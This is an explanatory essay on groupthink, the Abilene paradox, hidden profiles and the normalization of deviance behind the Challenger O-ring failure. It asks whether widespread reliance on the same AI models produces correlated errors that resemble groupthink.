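# When shared organizational norms become groupthink, and whether AI monoculture replicates it

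## What are groupthink, normalization of deviance and AI monoculture?

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the poor decisions groups make when members' wish to agree overrides their appraisal of the alternatives. Normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, occurs when an organization gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards. Institutional rigidity occurs when an organization keeps its routines and beliefs after the conditions that made them useful have changed. Every organization needs shared norms about how to judge a case, whom to trust and when to stop arguing, and all three problems grow out of these norms.

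AI monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same AI model or on a few very similar ones. These decision-makers may share no norms. A bank in Ohio and a hospital in Leeds that have never dealt with each other can use the same model, and if that model tends to miss a certain kind of problem, both may now miss it too. This resembles groupthink, but how closely depends on which of the word's two quite different meanings is used.

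### The word "groupthink"

The journalist William H. Whyte introduced the word "groupthink" in *Groupthink* (Whyte, 1952), an article in the business magazine Fortune. He used it to mean a "rationalized conformity", an openly argued philosophy that the group's values are right and good as well as convenient. He distinguished this from ordinary conformity, which he regarded as an old human failing. Whyte worried that people would willingly give themselves up to the group because it felt secure. He drew his evidence from American culture at large. Students were crowding into personnel courses, and the heroes of magazine stories had grown more submissive between the mid-1930s and 1950. In the bestselling novel *The Caine Mutiny*, an officer saves the ship by relieving an incompetent captain, and the moral is that he was wrong to do it. The article does not discuss committees that make bad decisions.

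Nearly twenty years later, Janis gave the word a much narrower meaning in his 1971 article *Groupthink*. The article started from a question President Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961: how could he and his advisers have been so stupid? Janis blamed a way of thinking that takes over in close-knit groups, where the search for agreement can become so strong that members stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He modelled the word on the newspeak of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and did not credit Whyte. His book *Victims of Groupthink* followed in 1972, with a revised edition in 1982. Management textbooks now teach the concept as Janis's own, and Pol, Bridgman and Cummings, in *Whyte-Out*, investigate how Whyte came to be left out of this account.

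The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who advised President Kennedy, is Janis's best-known example. Schlesinger objected strongly to the invasion in a memorandum to the president and the secretary of state, but said almost nothing in the key meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside at a party and told him to stop pressing his objections. When the president went round the table for a final vote, he did not call on Schlesinger.

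Janis argued that groupthink grows as a group gets closer, because members absorb its norms and soften their criticism even in their own heads. He expected closeness to reduce silence from fear of punishment, since members who feel accepted worry less about what will happen if they speak up. Schlesinger fits this account rather badly, because he knew exactly what his doubts were and had put them on paper. Janis's cases therefore include both people who lost their doubts and people who kept them but said nothing, and the difference matters to anyone looking for groupthink in a new setting.

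### Three routes to a shared error

People can make the same mistake because they feel pressure to agree, because they slowly get used to a risk, or because each consults the same source alone. Only the first is groupthink in Janis's sense. It requires a group whose members know one another, want to stay on good terms, and adjust what they say or think to fit in. This adjustment is conformity, in which a person changes their stated answer because they have seen what others answered.

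Sometimes the pressure to agree is imaginary. *The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974) describes how Harvey's father-in-law, in Coleman, Texas, suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner, in 104-degree heat and a car without air conditioning. All four family members went, and four hours later they discovered that none of them had wanted to. The father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored. Harvey saw the same thing at a company he called Ozyx, where the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager each told a consultant privately that a costly project would fail. Each believed the other two were committed to it, so when they met, they praised the project and voted unanimously to fund it for another year.

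In the Abilene paradox, members of a group misread one another and so choose something none of them wants. An anonymous poll just before the decision would distinguish this from groupthink, because most members would oppose the plan in an Abilene case, whereas in a pure case of groupthink most would favour it, having talked themselves into believing in it. Harvey went further and argued that much of what people blame on the tyranny of the group is really agreement that nobody has noticed. Some of his evidence for this is weak. He relied on testimony from the Watergate hearings, in which White House and campaign officials said they had privately disliked the plan to bug their opponents, but officials caught up in a scandal have an incentive to remember having had doubts.

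Unlike groupthink, habituation does not require anyone to be agreeable. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan revisits her study of NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers kept finding damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time, they first treated it as a possible danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. Each safe return became a precedent for the next flight. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan says more generally that conduct outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation."

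Social scientists first explained Challenger with Janis's list of groupthink symptoms, and that account dominated until Vaughan's book came out in 1996, according to Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*. In Vaughan's reconstruction, the discussion on the night before the launch was "heated and adversarial", which fits that account poorly. Engineers voiced their objections to the people who could have stopped the flight, so excessive amiability was not what went wrong that night.

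Institutional rigidity resembles habituation, but the organization keeps its standard after circumstances change, whereas in normalization of deviance it lets the standard slip while the danger stays the same. For example, an insurer that once lost a batch of paper files might have ordered two clerks to initial every claim. Years after the files went digital, the clerks might still be initialling claims even though the reason for the rule is gone. Nobody is suppressing an objection, and nobody has gradually come to accept a risk.

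The remaining route, the common source, needs no group and is older than AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI and forecasting, describes a precedent in finance, where institutions used the same risk models and so held positions that looked diversified until they failed together. AI adds foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that many products and organizations then build on. A tool that sorts a bank's complaints and a tool that summarizes a clinic's notes can have different brand names but run on the same foundation model.

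Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define monoculture as many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. They take the comparison from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a field of identical crops. In their main example, two firms each need to hire one person. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the applicants or buy a ranking from a vendor, which sells every firm the same list. If both firms buy the list and it ranks an applicant too low, both underrate that applicant, even though they never discussed it. Polyculture is the opposite arrangement, in which decision-makers rely on different models or methods.

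*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) defines monoculture in much the same way, as many decision-makers using one model. There is good reason to extend the definition to a few very similar models. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out that models from different companies often share a basic design, overlapping training data and similar training methods. Buying from two vendors may therefore provide less variety than it appears to, though how much less has to be measured.

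It also matters whether the model decides or only advises. In the hiring example, the ranking determines who gets the job. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* considers people who consult a model and then make up their own minds. In that case, the model's error becomes a shared error only if people take its advice. The paper uses the term "epistemic monoculture" for the loss of variety in human judgment when forecasters defer to AI systems that fail in the same ways.

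The three routes can look identical from outside because each ends in matching answers. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a fraud-detection system with five AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), all adapted from one model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the model always misreads. All five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case, in which the agents have not influenced one another, from conformity bias, in which one agent makes a mistake and the others go along with it.

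One way to distinguish such cases is to imagine asking the members again in separate rooms. If pressure produced the agreement, some of it should disappear. If they all consulted the same source, their answers won't change, because they weren't influencing each other to begin with. If the cause is habituation, separating them also does little because they have all grown used to the risk, so it is better to ask a newcomer.

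### Similar answers and wrong answers

Identical answers can all be right. If ten pupils give the same date for the fall of the Bastille, they probably agree because they know it. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly note that in their model, if every firm used the correct ranking, the best applicants would get the jobs and the total benefit would be as high as possible.

Homogenization and correlated error are two different things to measure. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of outputs across people or models, whether or not those outputs are mistaken. Correlated error is the tendency of two or more judges, human or machine, to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but made the stories as a whole more alike. This is homogenization but not correlated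 error, because a story cannot be incorrect. The loss of variety may still matter, but it does not show that anyone's judgment has failed.

The direction of errors matters because opposite errors cancel when averaged. If the true figure is 100 and two forecasters say 90 and 110, their average is exactly right. If they say 110 and 112, their average is 11 too high. Similarly, an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models or people into a single judgment, helps little when all its members err in the same direction.

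Raw agreement is a poor guide to groupthink, normalization of deviance or AI monoculture. Two judges who are each right 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 90 percent of cases, even if neither influences the other and they share no common source. A measurement therefore needs a baseline, the level of similarity or agreement to expect without the effect being tested. Choosing a baseline is difficult because some cases are hard for everybody. If two judges each err on 10 cases in 100 and their errors are independent, they would both err on about one case. But judges who have nothing in common will still tend to fail together on the hard cases, so they can share more errors than independence would predict.

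### Four tests for AI monoculture

Under a strict reading of Janis's definition, AI monoculture is not groupthink, because strangers who use the same model are not a cohesive group and cannot feel pressure to agree with people they have never met. It may still cause the same failures of judgment by a different route, but only if four things are true. A case that shows only shared errors is correlated error. That may do just as much harm, but it is a different problem, because encouraging people to speak up does not help when nobody had doubts.

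1. The errors are shared. Decision-makers who rely on the same or similar models are wrong on the same cases, in the same direction, more often than a fair baseline predicts. Similar wording, similar style or a high rate of agreement is not enough.

2. Dissent is lost. People who would otherwise have reached or voiced a different view no longer do. On a strict reading someone must have had the doubt and dropped or hidden it, as Schlesinger did. On a looser reading it is enough that the doubt never formed because the model's answer arrived first. Either way the evidence has to include a comparison with what the same sort of people think when they work without the model.

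3. Agreement is mistaken for confirmation. Janis observed that when people who respect one another reach a unanimous view, each tends to feel that it must be true. The counterpart here is a person or organization that grows more confident because a second answer matches the first, although both come from one source and the second adds little or no new evidence. Someone who sees the match and discounts it has not made this mistake.

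4. The error persists against contrary evidence. For Janis, loyalty to a policy that is plainly going badly was one of the key characteristics of groupthink. In 1964 some of President Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to the negotiating table, and when someone asked what would happen if it did not, the answer was another four weeks. A mistake that a thousand users make on Monday and correct on Tuesday, once the facts are in, does not meet this test. One that they go on making after the facts are in does.

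## How strong is the evidence that groupthink causes bad decisions?

Janis explained the Bay of Pigs with a chain of causes that starts with a close-knit group and ends in a bad decision. Later research supports some of the links, chiefly those involving a domineering leader and careless procedure. It gives little support to the link Janis cared about most, that closeness itself puts a group at risk of groupthink.

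### Janis's chain of causes

According to Yale Alumni Magazine, the idea of groupthink came to Janis in a seminar, when he suggested that Kennedy's White House might have behaved like the groups of ordinary citizens he studied, which often slid into agreement when solidarity was strong. By 1977 Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann had turned the idea into a diagram, which *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reproduces and criticizes.

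The diagram begins with the conditions that lead to groupthink. The group is cohesive, meaning roughly that members like one another and value belonging. Janis held that cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The group also has structural faults: it is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, no rule requires members to work through the alternatives, and members share a background and ideology. Finally, the group is under stress because it faces a serious threat, sees little hope of a better plan than the leader's, and has lost confidence after recent failures or in the face of a very hard problem or a moral dilemma.

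These conditions produce concurrence-seeking, a drive to agree that Janis and Mann regarded as a collective way of avoiding the stress of a hard choice. Concurrence-seeking then produces eight symptoms:

- an illusion that the group is invulnerable
- a belief that the group is inherently moral
- shared rationalizations that explain warnings away
- stereotyped views of outsiders and opponents
- self-censorship
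- an illusion that everyone agrees
- pressure on anyone who dissents
- "mindguards", members who take it on themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information

The symptoms in turn lead to seven defects in how the group decides. Members consider too few alternatives and too few objectives. They do not re-examine the option they prefer or the ones they have rejected. They search poorly for information, favour information that suits them, and make no contingency plan. A group with these defects will probably fail, though it may succeed by luck.

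Much of the Bay of Pigs decision fits the groupthink model. Kennedy's advisers admired him and had just come into office with him. Secrecy kept the State Department's Cuba specialists out of the discussion, and Kennedy let the CIA's planners answer every doubt. Schlesinger's silence in the meetings was self-censorship, and Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard when he told Schlesinger to stop objecting. The plainest defect was the contingency plan. The advisers believed the exiles could escape to the Escambray mountains if the landing failed, but a map would have shown them about 80 miles of swamp and jungle in between. Castro's forces beat some 1,400 exiles within three days and captured most of them. The stress condition fits less well, because the administration was three months old and had no recent failures.

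Janis's contrast case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and many of the same advisers had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. They argued for days over an air strike, a naval blockade and other options, and Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would talk freely. They chose a blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. The group was close-knit on both occasions, and the danger was far greater in 1962, but its leadership and procedures had changed. The comparison is some evidence that leadership and procedure matter, but it can't show that cohesion does harm because it includes no group whose members barely knew each other.

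### Tests on historical decisions

Most early research consisted of case studies, in which someone reads about a bad decision and looks for Janis's symptoms. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews these and the stricter tests that followed. In one such test, McCauley (1989) checked each of Janis's own seven cases for eight of the conditions that should cause groupthink. McCauley split the missile crisis in two because Kennedy's group agreed very quickly that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley thought was groupthink, and only then deliberated carefully about which response to choose.

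| Decision | Groupthink? | Conditions present, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | Yes | 8 |
| Escalation in Vietnam | Yes | 6 |
| Missile crisis: military response | Yes | 6 |
| Bay of Pigs | Yes | 5 |
| Crossing into North Korea, 1950 | Yes | 5 |
| Pearl Harbor | Yes | 3 |
| Missile crisis: choice of blockade | No | 5 |
| Marshall Plan | No | 4 |

The number of groupthink conditions present is a poor guide to whether a decision was good or bad. Before Pearl Harbor, the American naval commander and his staff concentrated on training despite warnings of a Japanese attack. This decision is classed as groupthink and had three of the conditions, while the careful decision to blockade Cuba had five. Aldag and Fuller point out that cohesion and an outside threat were present in all eight decisions, so we cannot tell from these cases whether either one matters. Of the other six conditions,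 McCauley found 21 of a possible 36 in the groupthink decisions (58 percent) and 5 of 12 in the others (42 percent). Without Watergate, the groupthink figure falls to 50 percent.

Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992) ran the most ambitious archival study. They examined Janis's seven cases and three more that he had named as candidates. They used books and articles about each decision to describe the group with a Q-sort, in which a coder sorts a fixed set of statements from most to least characteristic of the group. They then compared each description with those of a perfect example of groupthink and a perfect example of vigilant decision-making. Esser reports that Janis's five fiascos resembled groupthink and his two successes resembled vigilant decision-making. Of the three added cases, only the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany resembled groupthink. The other two were President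 Ford's rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship that Cambodia had seized, and President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Iran mission still ended in disaster, so a group can fail even when it deliberates fairly well.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the model predicted the next. Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted concurrence-seeking, which strongly predicted the symptoms, and the symptoms strongly predicted the defects. Cohesion and the stressful situation had only weak links to concurrence-seeking, and the researchers suggested a simpler model without them. This is the best evidence for the middle of Janis's chain. But ten cases are very few for estimating so many links, and the coders relied on histories whose writers knew how the decisions had turned out.

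Janis helped test the last link, from defects to bad outcomes. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 and found that decisions with more defects turned out worse for American interests and did more to increase international conflict. But almost any theory of decision-making would predict this, and the study did not test whether a wish to agree had caused the defects.

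Evidence from companies is more mixed. Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, applied a similar Q-sort to the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies, comparing each team's good times with its bad times. The results roughly matched Janis's patterns. However, successful teams also showed some supposed signs of groupthink, such as cohesion and strong, opinionated leaders, and some failing teams had argued until they split into factions.

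### Tests in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can vary one condition while holding the others constant. Flowers (1977) asked teams of undergraduates to resolve a crisis at a school where an ageing teacher could no longer keep order in class. Some teams consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members were friends made no difference.

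Leana (1985) asked students to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Directive leaders again reduced the number of solutions teams discussed. Contrary to Janis's prediction, members of the less cohesive teams held back more information. Two later studies also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. Janis expected friends to be less afraid of speaking up, but also to soften their criticism. In these experiments, the first effect seems to have been larger.

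Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, combined the results of nine laboratory studies and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on decision quality. Esser notes a possible exception in their data: cohesion may harm decisions in large groups when it is based on members' liking for one another rather than on commitment to the task or pride in the group.

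In Janis's defence, he never said that cohesion was enough by itself. A cohesive group with a fair leader and little stress should do fine, and an average over all cohesive groups could hide damage in a few. The proper test combines cohesion with his other conditions, and the results there are mixed. Courtright (1978) found the least open disagreement in teams whose members believed they were compatible and had been told to cooperate because time was short, but these teams did not make worse decisions. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) told some groups that if they did badly, trainers would show their videotape in classes. Cohesive groups under this threat decided poorly, as Janis would expect, but so did uncohesive groups under little threat. In another experiment, groups under the same pressure did better when they had an excuse ready for failing, which fits Janis's idea that groupthink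 is a way of coping with stress.

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, count fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink over 25 years. They note that few experiments produced the low-quality decisions that supposedly characterize it. Park's earlier review (1990) found that most studies supported only some of the predictions they tested.

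Park later tested the model more fully in an experiment where participants role-played a decision. Aldag (2022) reports in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* that two of the model's 23 predictions held and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Park concluded that Janis's predictions were "only partially correct", which Aldag considers far too kind. Aldag also thinks the shortage of direct tests has become more obvious since the 1990s. Experiments in a newer paper, *In no uncertain terms*, found that cohesion had no effect on group decisions under low uncertainty. This is weak evidence against Janis because he was writing about frightened people with a great deal at stake.

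Directive leadership is the condition with the most consistent laboratory support, but that support is weaker than it looks. Aldag and Fuller point out that a directive leader is, almost by definition, someone who promotes one view and closes off discussion of the others. If an experimenter trains a leader to do this and then counts fewer alternatives, the cause and the effect are nearly the same thing. A study by Kameda and Sugimori (1993) is somewhat more informative. It found that groups that had to reach unanimity made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

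Researchers have also struggled to measure the eight symptoms. Most are private beliefs, so Park recommended asking group members directly. Richardson (1994) did so with a commercial questionnaire that has five questions for each symptom. If a symptom is a single thing, people's answers to its five questions should correlate. Psychologists score this consistency from 0 to 1 and usually want about 0.7, but the scores for the individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46. Esser reanalysed the answers and found three underlying factors instead of eight. The questionnaire may be poor, but the symptoms also may not be distinct, and they may not belong together. *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams*, a study of newborn intensive care, likewise states that no empirical evidence shows groupthink to be a single underlying condition.

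### Fiascos, hindsight and politics

Janis mostly chose decisions that he already knew had failed. Aldag and Fuller object that people who know about a bad outcome tend to infer a bad process. A focus on failures also leaves out the groups that had the same symptoms and did well. Suppose self-censorship came before eight out of ten fiascos. If it also came before eight out of ten successes, it would not help explain the failures.

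Janis did include two successes, and some later researchers took more care. Hensley and Griffin (1986) studied the Kent State University trustees' decision to build a gymnasium annex on part of the site where National Guardsmen had shot students in 1970. They required at least two examples of each symptom, used no example twice and dropped any evidence that another source disputed. They still found most elements of groupthink. Rules like these make it harder to cherry-pick evidence, but they do not remove hindsight bias.

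Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had come out since Janis wrote. Much of this evidence did not support Janis's groupthink explanation. Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and they particularly wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. On this reading, the advisers' wish to preserve the group was a minor cause of these decisions.

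Turner and Pratkanis nevertheless count Kramer among those who would reformulate the theory rather than reject it, because Kramer suggests that a desire to keep political power might produce groupthink in government. This version keeps the term but drops much of Janis's explanation, in which people agree for the sake of the group. McCauley's study gives Kramer some independent support. McCauley judged that in most of the groupthink decisions members had come to believe in what they were doing, but that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions some people agreed in public and kept their doubts. Schlesinger certainly kept his doubts about the Bay of Pigs. That decision, the most famous example of groupthink, may therefore owe more to advisers who could see what the president wanted than to a close group that convinced itself of an illusion.

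Aldag and Fuller complain more broadly that defenders switch between two versions of the theory. In the strong version, Janis's conditions, symptoms and defects occur together in a fixed order, and no study has found the full set. In the weak version, a few symptoms are enough, but most groups that reach a decision show confidence in it and some pressure to agree, so finding these symptoms proves little. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), who argued that groupthink contributed to the Challenger launch, prefer to treat groupthink as a syndrome, recognizable from the overall pattern even if parts are missing. Janis was stricter and wrote in 1989 that practically all the symptoms had to be present.

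The critics' evidence has limits too, as Aldag and Fuller admit. The experiments used students making pretend decisions, with none of the rivalries and power relations of a real cabinet. Turner and colleagues add that most of these experiments never got participants to see themselves as a group. Failing to create groupthink in a classroom in an hour does not show that it is absent from the White House. The full theory therefore remains unproven, and the claim about cohesion has done badly whenever researchers have managed to test it.

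Baron (2005) instead concluded from the failed tests that Janis was right about the symptoms but wrong to think they needed such special conditions. In his view, people suppress dissent and overrate their own side in all sorts of groups, including temporary ones that face no crisis. They need only identify with the group, recognize its norm and feel unsure of their own judgment. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in Janis's model and finds that researchers have adequately tested only a few, which makes a shorter list of causes attractive.

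Baron's argument would explain why cohesion predicts so little, since loosely knit groups would show the symptoms too. It also makes the symptoms much less useful for explaining disasters, because symptoms that common must also precede plenty of sound decisions. Baron sets less demanding conditions for groupthink, but they may still exclude AI monoculture. People must identify with a group and know what its members think, and someone who consults a model alone may do neither.

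### Hidden profiles

Groups can also make bad decisions when nobody is holding back a doubt, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, problems in which the facts that favour the best option are scattered among the members. The members can identify that option only by pooling what they know.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. Two pieces of evidence point to guilt and three to innocence. Suppose all five carry equal weight. Everyone knows both incriminating facts, but each person knows a different one of the three exonerating facts. Each person therefore has two facts for guilt and one for innocence, so all three would vote guilty, although the full evidence favours innocence by three to two. *Bringing Everyone to the Table*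 (2025), a study of AI-assisted group decisions, explains that voting or averaging is not enough in such cases and that members have to exchange what they know.

Discussion probably won't fix this, because a fact that all three people know is more likely to come up than a fact only one of them knows. Suppose each person has a 0.3 probability of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to one person then has a 0.3 probability of coming up. A fact known to all three goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out, so its probability of coming up is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. On average, the group will hear 1.3 of the two incriminating facts and 0.9 of the three exonerating ones. The discussion leans towards guilt even though everyone is honest and nobody feels any pressure.

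Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, called this biased sampling and added a second bias, that people tend to bring up facts that favour the option they already prefer. They tested the idea on groups of four students who had to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. All three had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student read everything, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student saw all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, although the four students together had the full list. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A.

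The students knew that their colleagues might have different information, but discussion still made their choices worse. In the groups where the researchers had made candidate B look best, support for B rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent afterwards. Stasser and Titus had expected groups that started out divided between B and C to examine the candidates more thoroughly and discover that A was best, but these groups did not choose A any more often. The seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts all had at least two members who had preferred A before the discussion.

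Many researchers have since replicated the basic finding. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, in which groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they chose. Hidden profiles can also mislead professionals. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on decisions in children's heart medicine, cites research in which clinical teams were significantly more likely to make a wrong diagnosis when a case contained a hidden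 profile.

These experiments are firmer evidence than anything that supports groupthink as a whole, because the experimenters know exactly what each member knew and the task has a best answer on the evidence provided. But the experimenters also arranged the facts to mislead, so the results cannot show how often real committees face a hidden profile. When each member's information is a fair sample of the whole, a quick vote is usually enough. Pooling information doesn't completely solve the problem either, because some members keep interpreting the evidence in light of their first preference even after every fact has been shared.

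Closeness may help a group with a hidden profile, although Janis's theory would suggest that it puts the group in more danger. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a mystery. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who already knew one another did better when each member had clues that nobody else had, because they pooled what they knew while strangers added up their separate opinions.

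## How do organizations come to accept warning signs as normal?

Before the booster seals failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, already had most of the relevant facts on file. Engineers had measured the damage to earlier seals, argued about it and written reports on it, but the shuttle kept flying because the two organizations had come to see the damage as normal. In a hidden-profile experiment, by contrast, a group goes wrong because its members never put their facts together.

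Vaughan (1996) argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that people drifted into the disaster while following their organization's rules. Each time engineers analysed some damage, judged it an acceptable risk and saw the next flight return safely, they came to accept that level of damage as normal, and only something worse would count as a warning next time. After about ten years of work on the case, Vaughan rejected the usual early explanation of "amoral calculation", in which managers under schedule pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

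### The O-ring record

Each booster was a stack of steel cases, with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealing each joint. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) documents, flight by flight, how the gas reached them.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas unexpectedly eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. The readiness review for the next flight did not cover it. In February 1984 another flight came back with damage in two joints, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers blamed jets of gas passing through holes in the insulating putty. They calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. With this calculated limit and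 a margin of about 5 percent, the next review accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Gas got past the primary ring in a field joint (a joint assembled at the launch site), and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". In June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found worse damage. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring had held, but it had begun to erode too.

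NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for each of the next six flights. He reasoned that the putty had hidden a faulty ring during the leak test, and that testing at higher pressure would prevent this. But higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, and the holes caused erosion. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. Witnesses from both organizations said they had known about the connection.

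The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette. A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been about an 8 percent chance of 24 successful launches in a row.

The Commission had already seen that NASA lowered its standards because it kept getting away with it. Vaughan added that the people doing this did not feel they were lowering standards, because every step came with an analysis, a signature and a precedent. That explanation fits most of the managers better than it fits the engineers closest to the seals. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, had reported in 1977 that leaving the joint design unchanged was "unacceptable". In July 1985 Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president of "a catastrophe of the highest order".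 Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" Yet even Boisjoly, who objected to flying outside normal conditions, later testified that he had felt there was a basis for continuing to fly within them.

### Cold launches and warm launches

Challenger's joints were at about 31°F when it launched, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The night before, managers had considered whether cold made damage more likely, but they compared only the seven flights with damaged field joints. The joint temperatures on those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no obvious pattern.

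The link between cold and damage appears once the undamaged flights are included. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all four flights launched below 66°F, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or warmer. The managers had looked only at damaged flights, the same mistake that Aldag and Fuller found in Janis's focus on fiascos.

The Commission counted only field joints, the type that failed on Challenger. Readers can use its flight-by-flight record to check whether the result depends on that choice or on the higher pressure of the leak test.

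| What is counted | Damage at 63°F or below | Damage at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all earlier flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| Field joints, only flights after the leak-test pressure rose | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Field or nozzle joints, all earlier flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 |

One of the 20 warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody knows what condition their seals were in. Leaving that flight out, if temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the seven flights with field-joint damage included all four of the coldest. The leak test does not account for this result, since the contrast between cold and warm flights is still strong among those tested at the higher pressure. But if nozzle damage counts as well, the chance rises to about 1 in 9, so an engineer looking at all the joints together could reasonably have been unsure.

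Thiokol had also tested O-rings in the laboratory by squeezing them between metal plates and then moving the plates apart, to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Together with a full count of the flights, these results were a good reason to wait for warmer weather.

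### Production pressure and structural secrecy

Production pressure is part of the reason the accepted range kept widening and never narrowed. According to Retro Report, Congress and NASA had decided that the shuttle could cover its costs by carrying payloads for the Defense Department and private customers, so it had to fly often. In 1985 NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The nine flights it made in 1985 already strained the system, and the Rogers Commission doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986. Some of the permanent fixes for the joint would have taken years, so calling the damage unacceptable might have grounded the fleet.

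This kind of pressure can work without anyone ordering a subordinate to take a risk. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problem reports that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a request to close the O-ring reports, although nobody had fixed the O-rings. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but the quality staff did not raise the problem at Challenger's readiness review because of it.

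The other reason is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way an organization's layers and specialisms keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody means to hide anything. After the 53°F flight, an 18-page briefing at Marshall included a warning that cold made leaks past the primary ring more likely. When the analysis reached NASA's top-level review, it was a single page with no mention of temperature. NASA also had a system for reporting anomalies to senior managers, but O-ring erosion was not reported through it because Marshall did not class the erosion as an anomaly.

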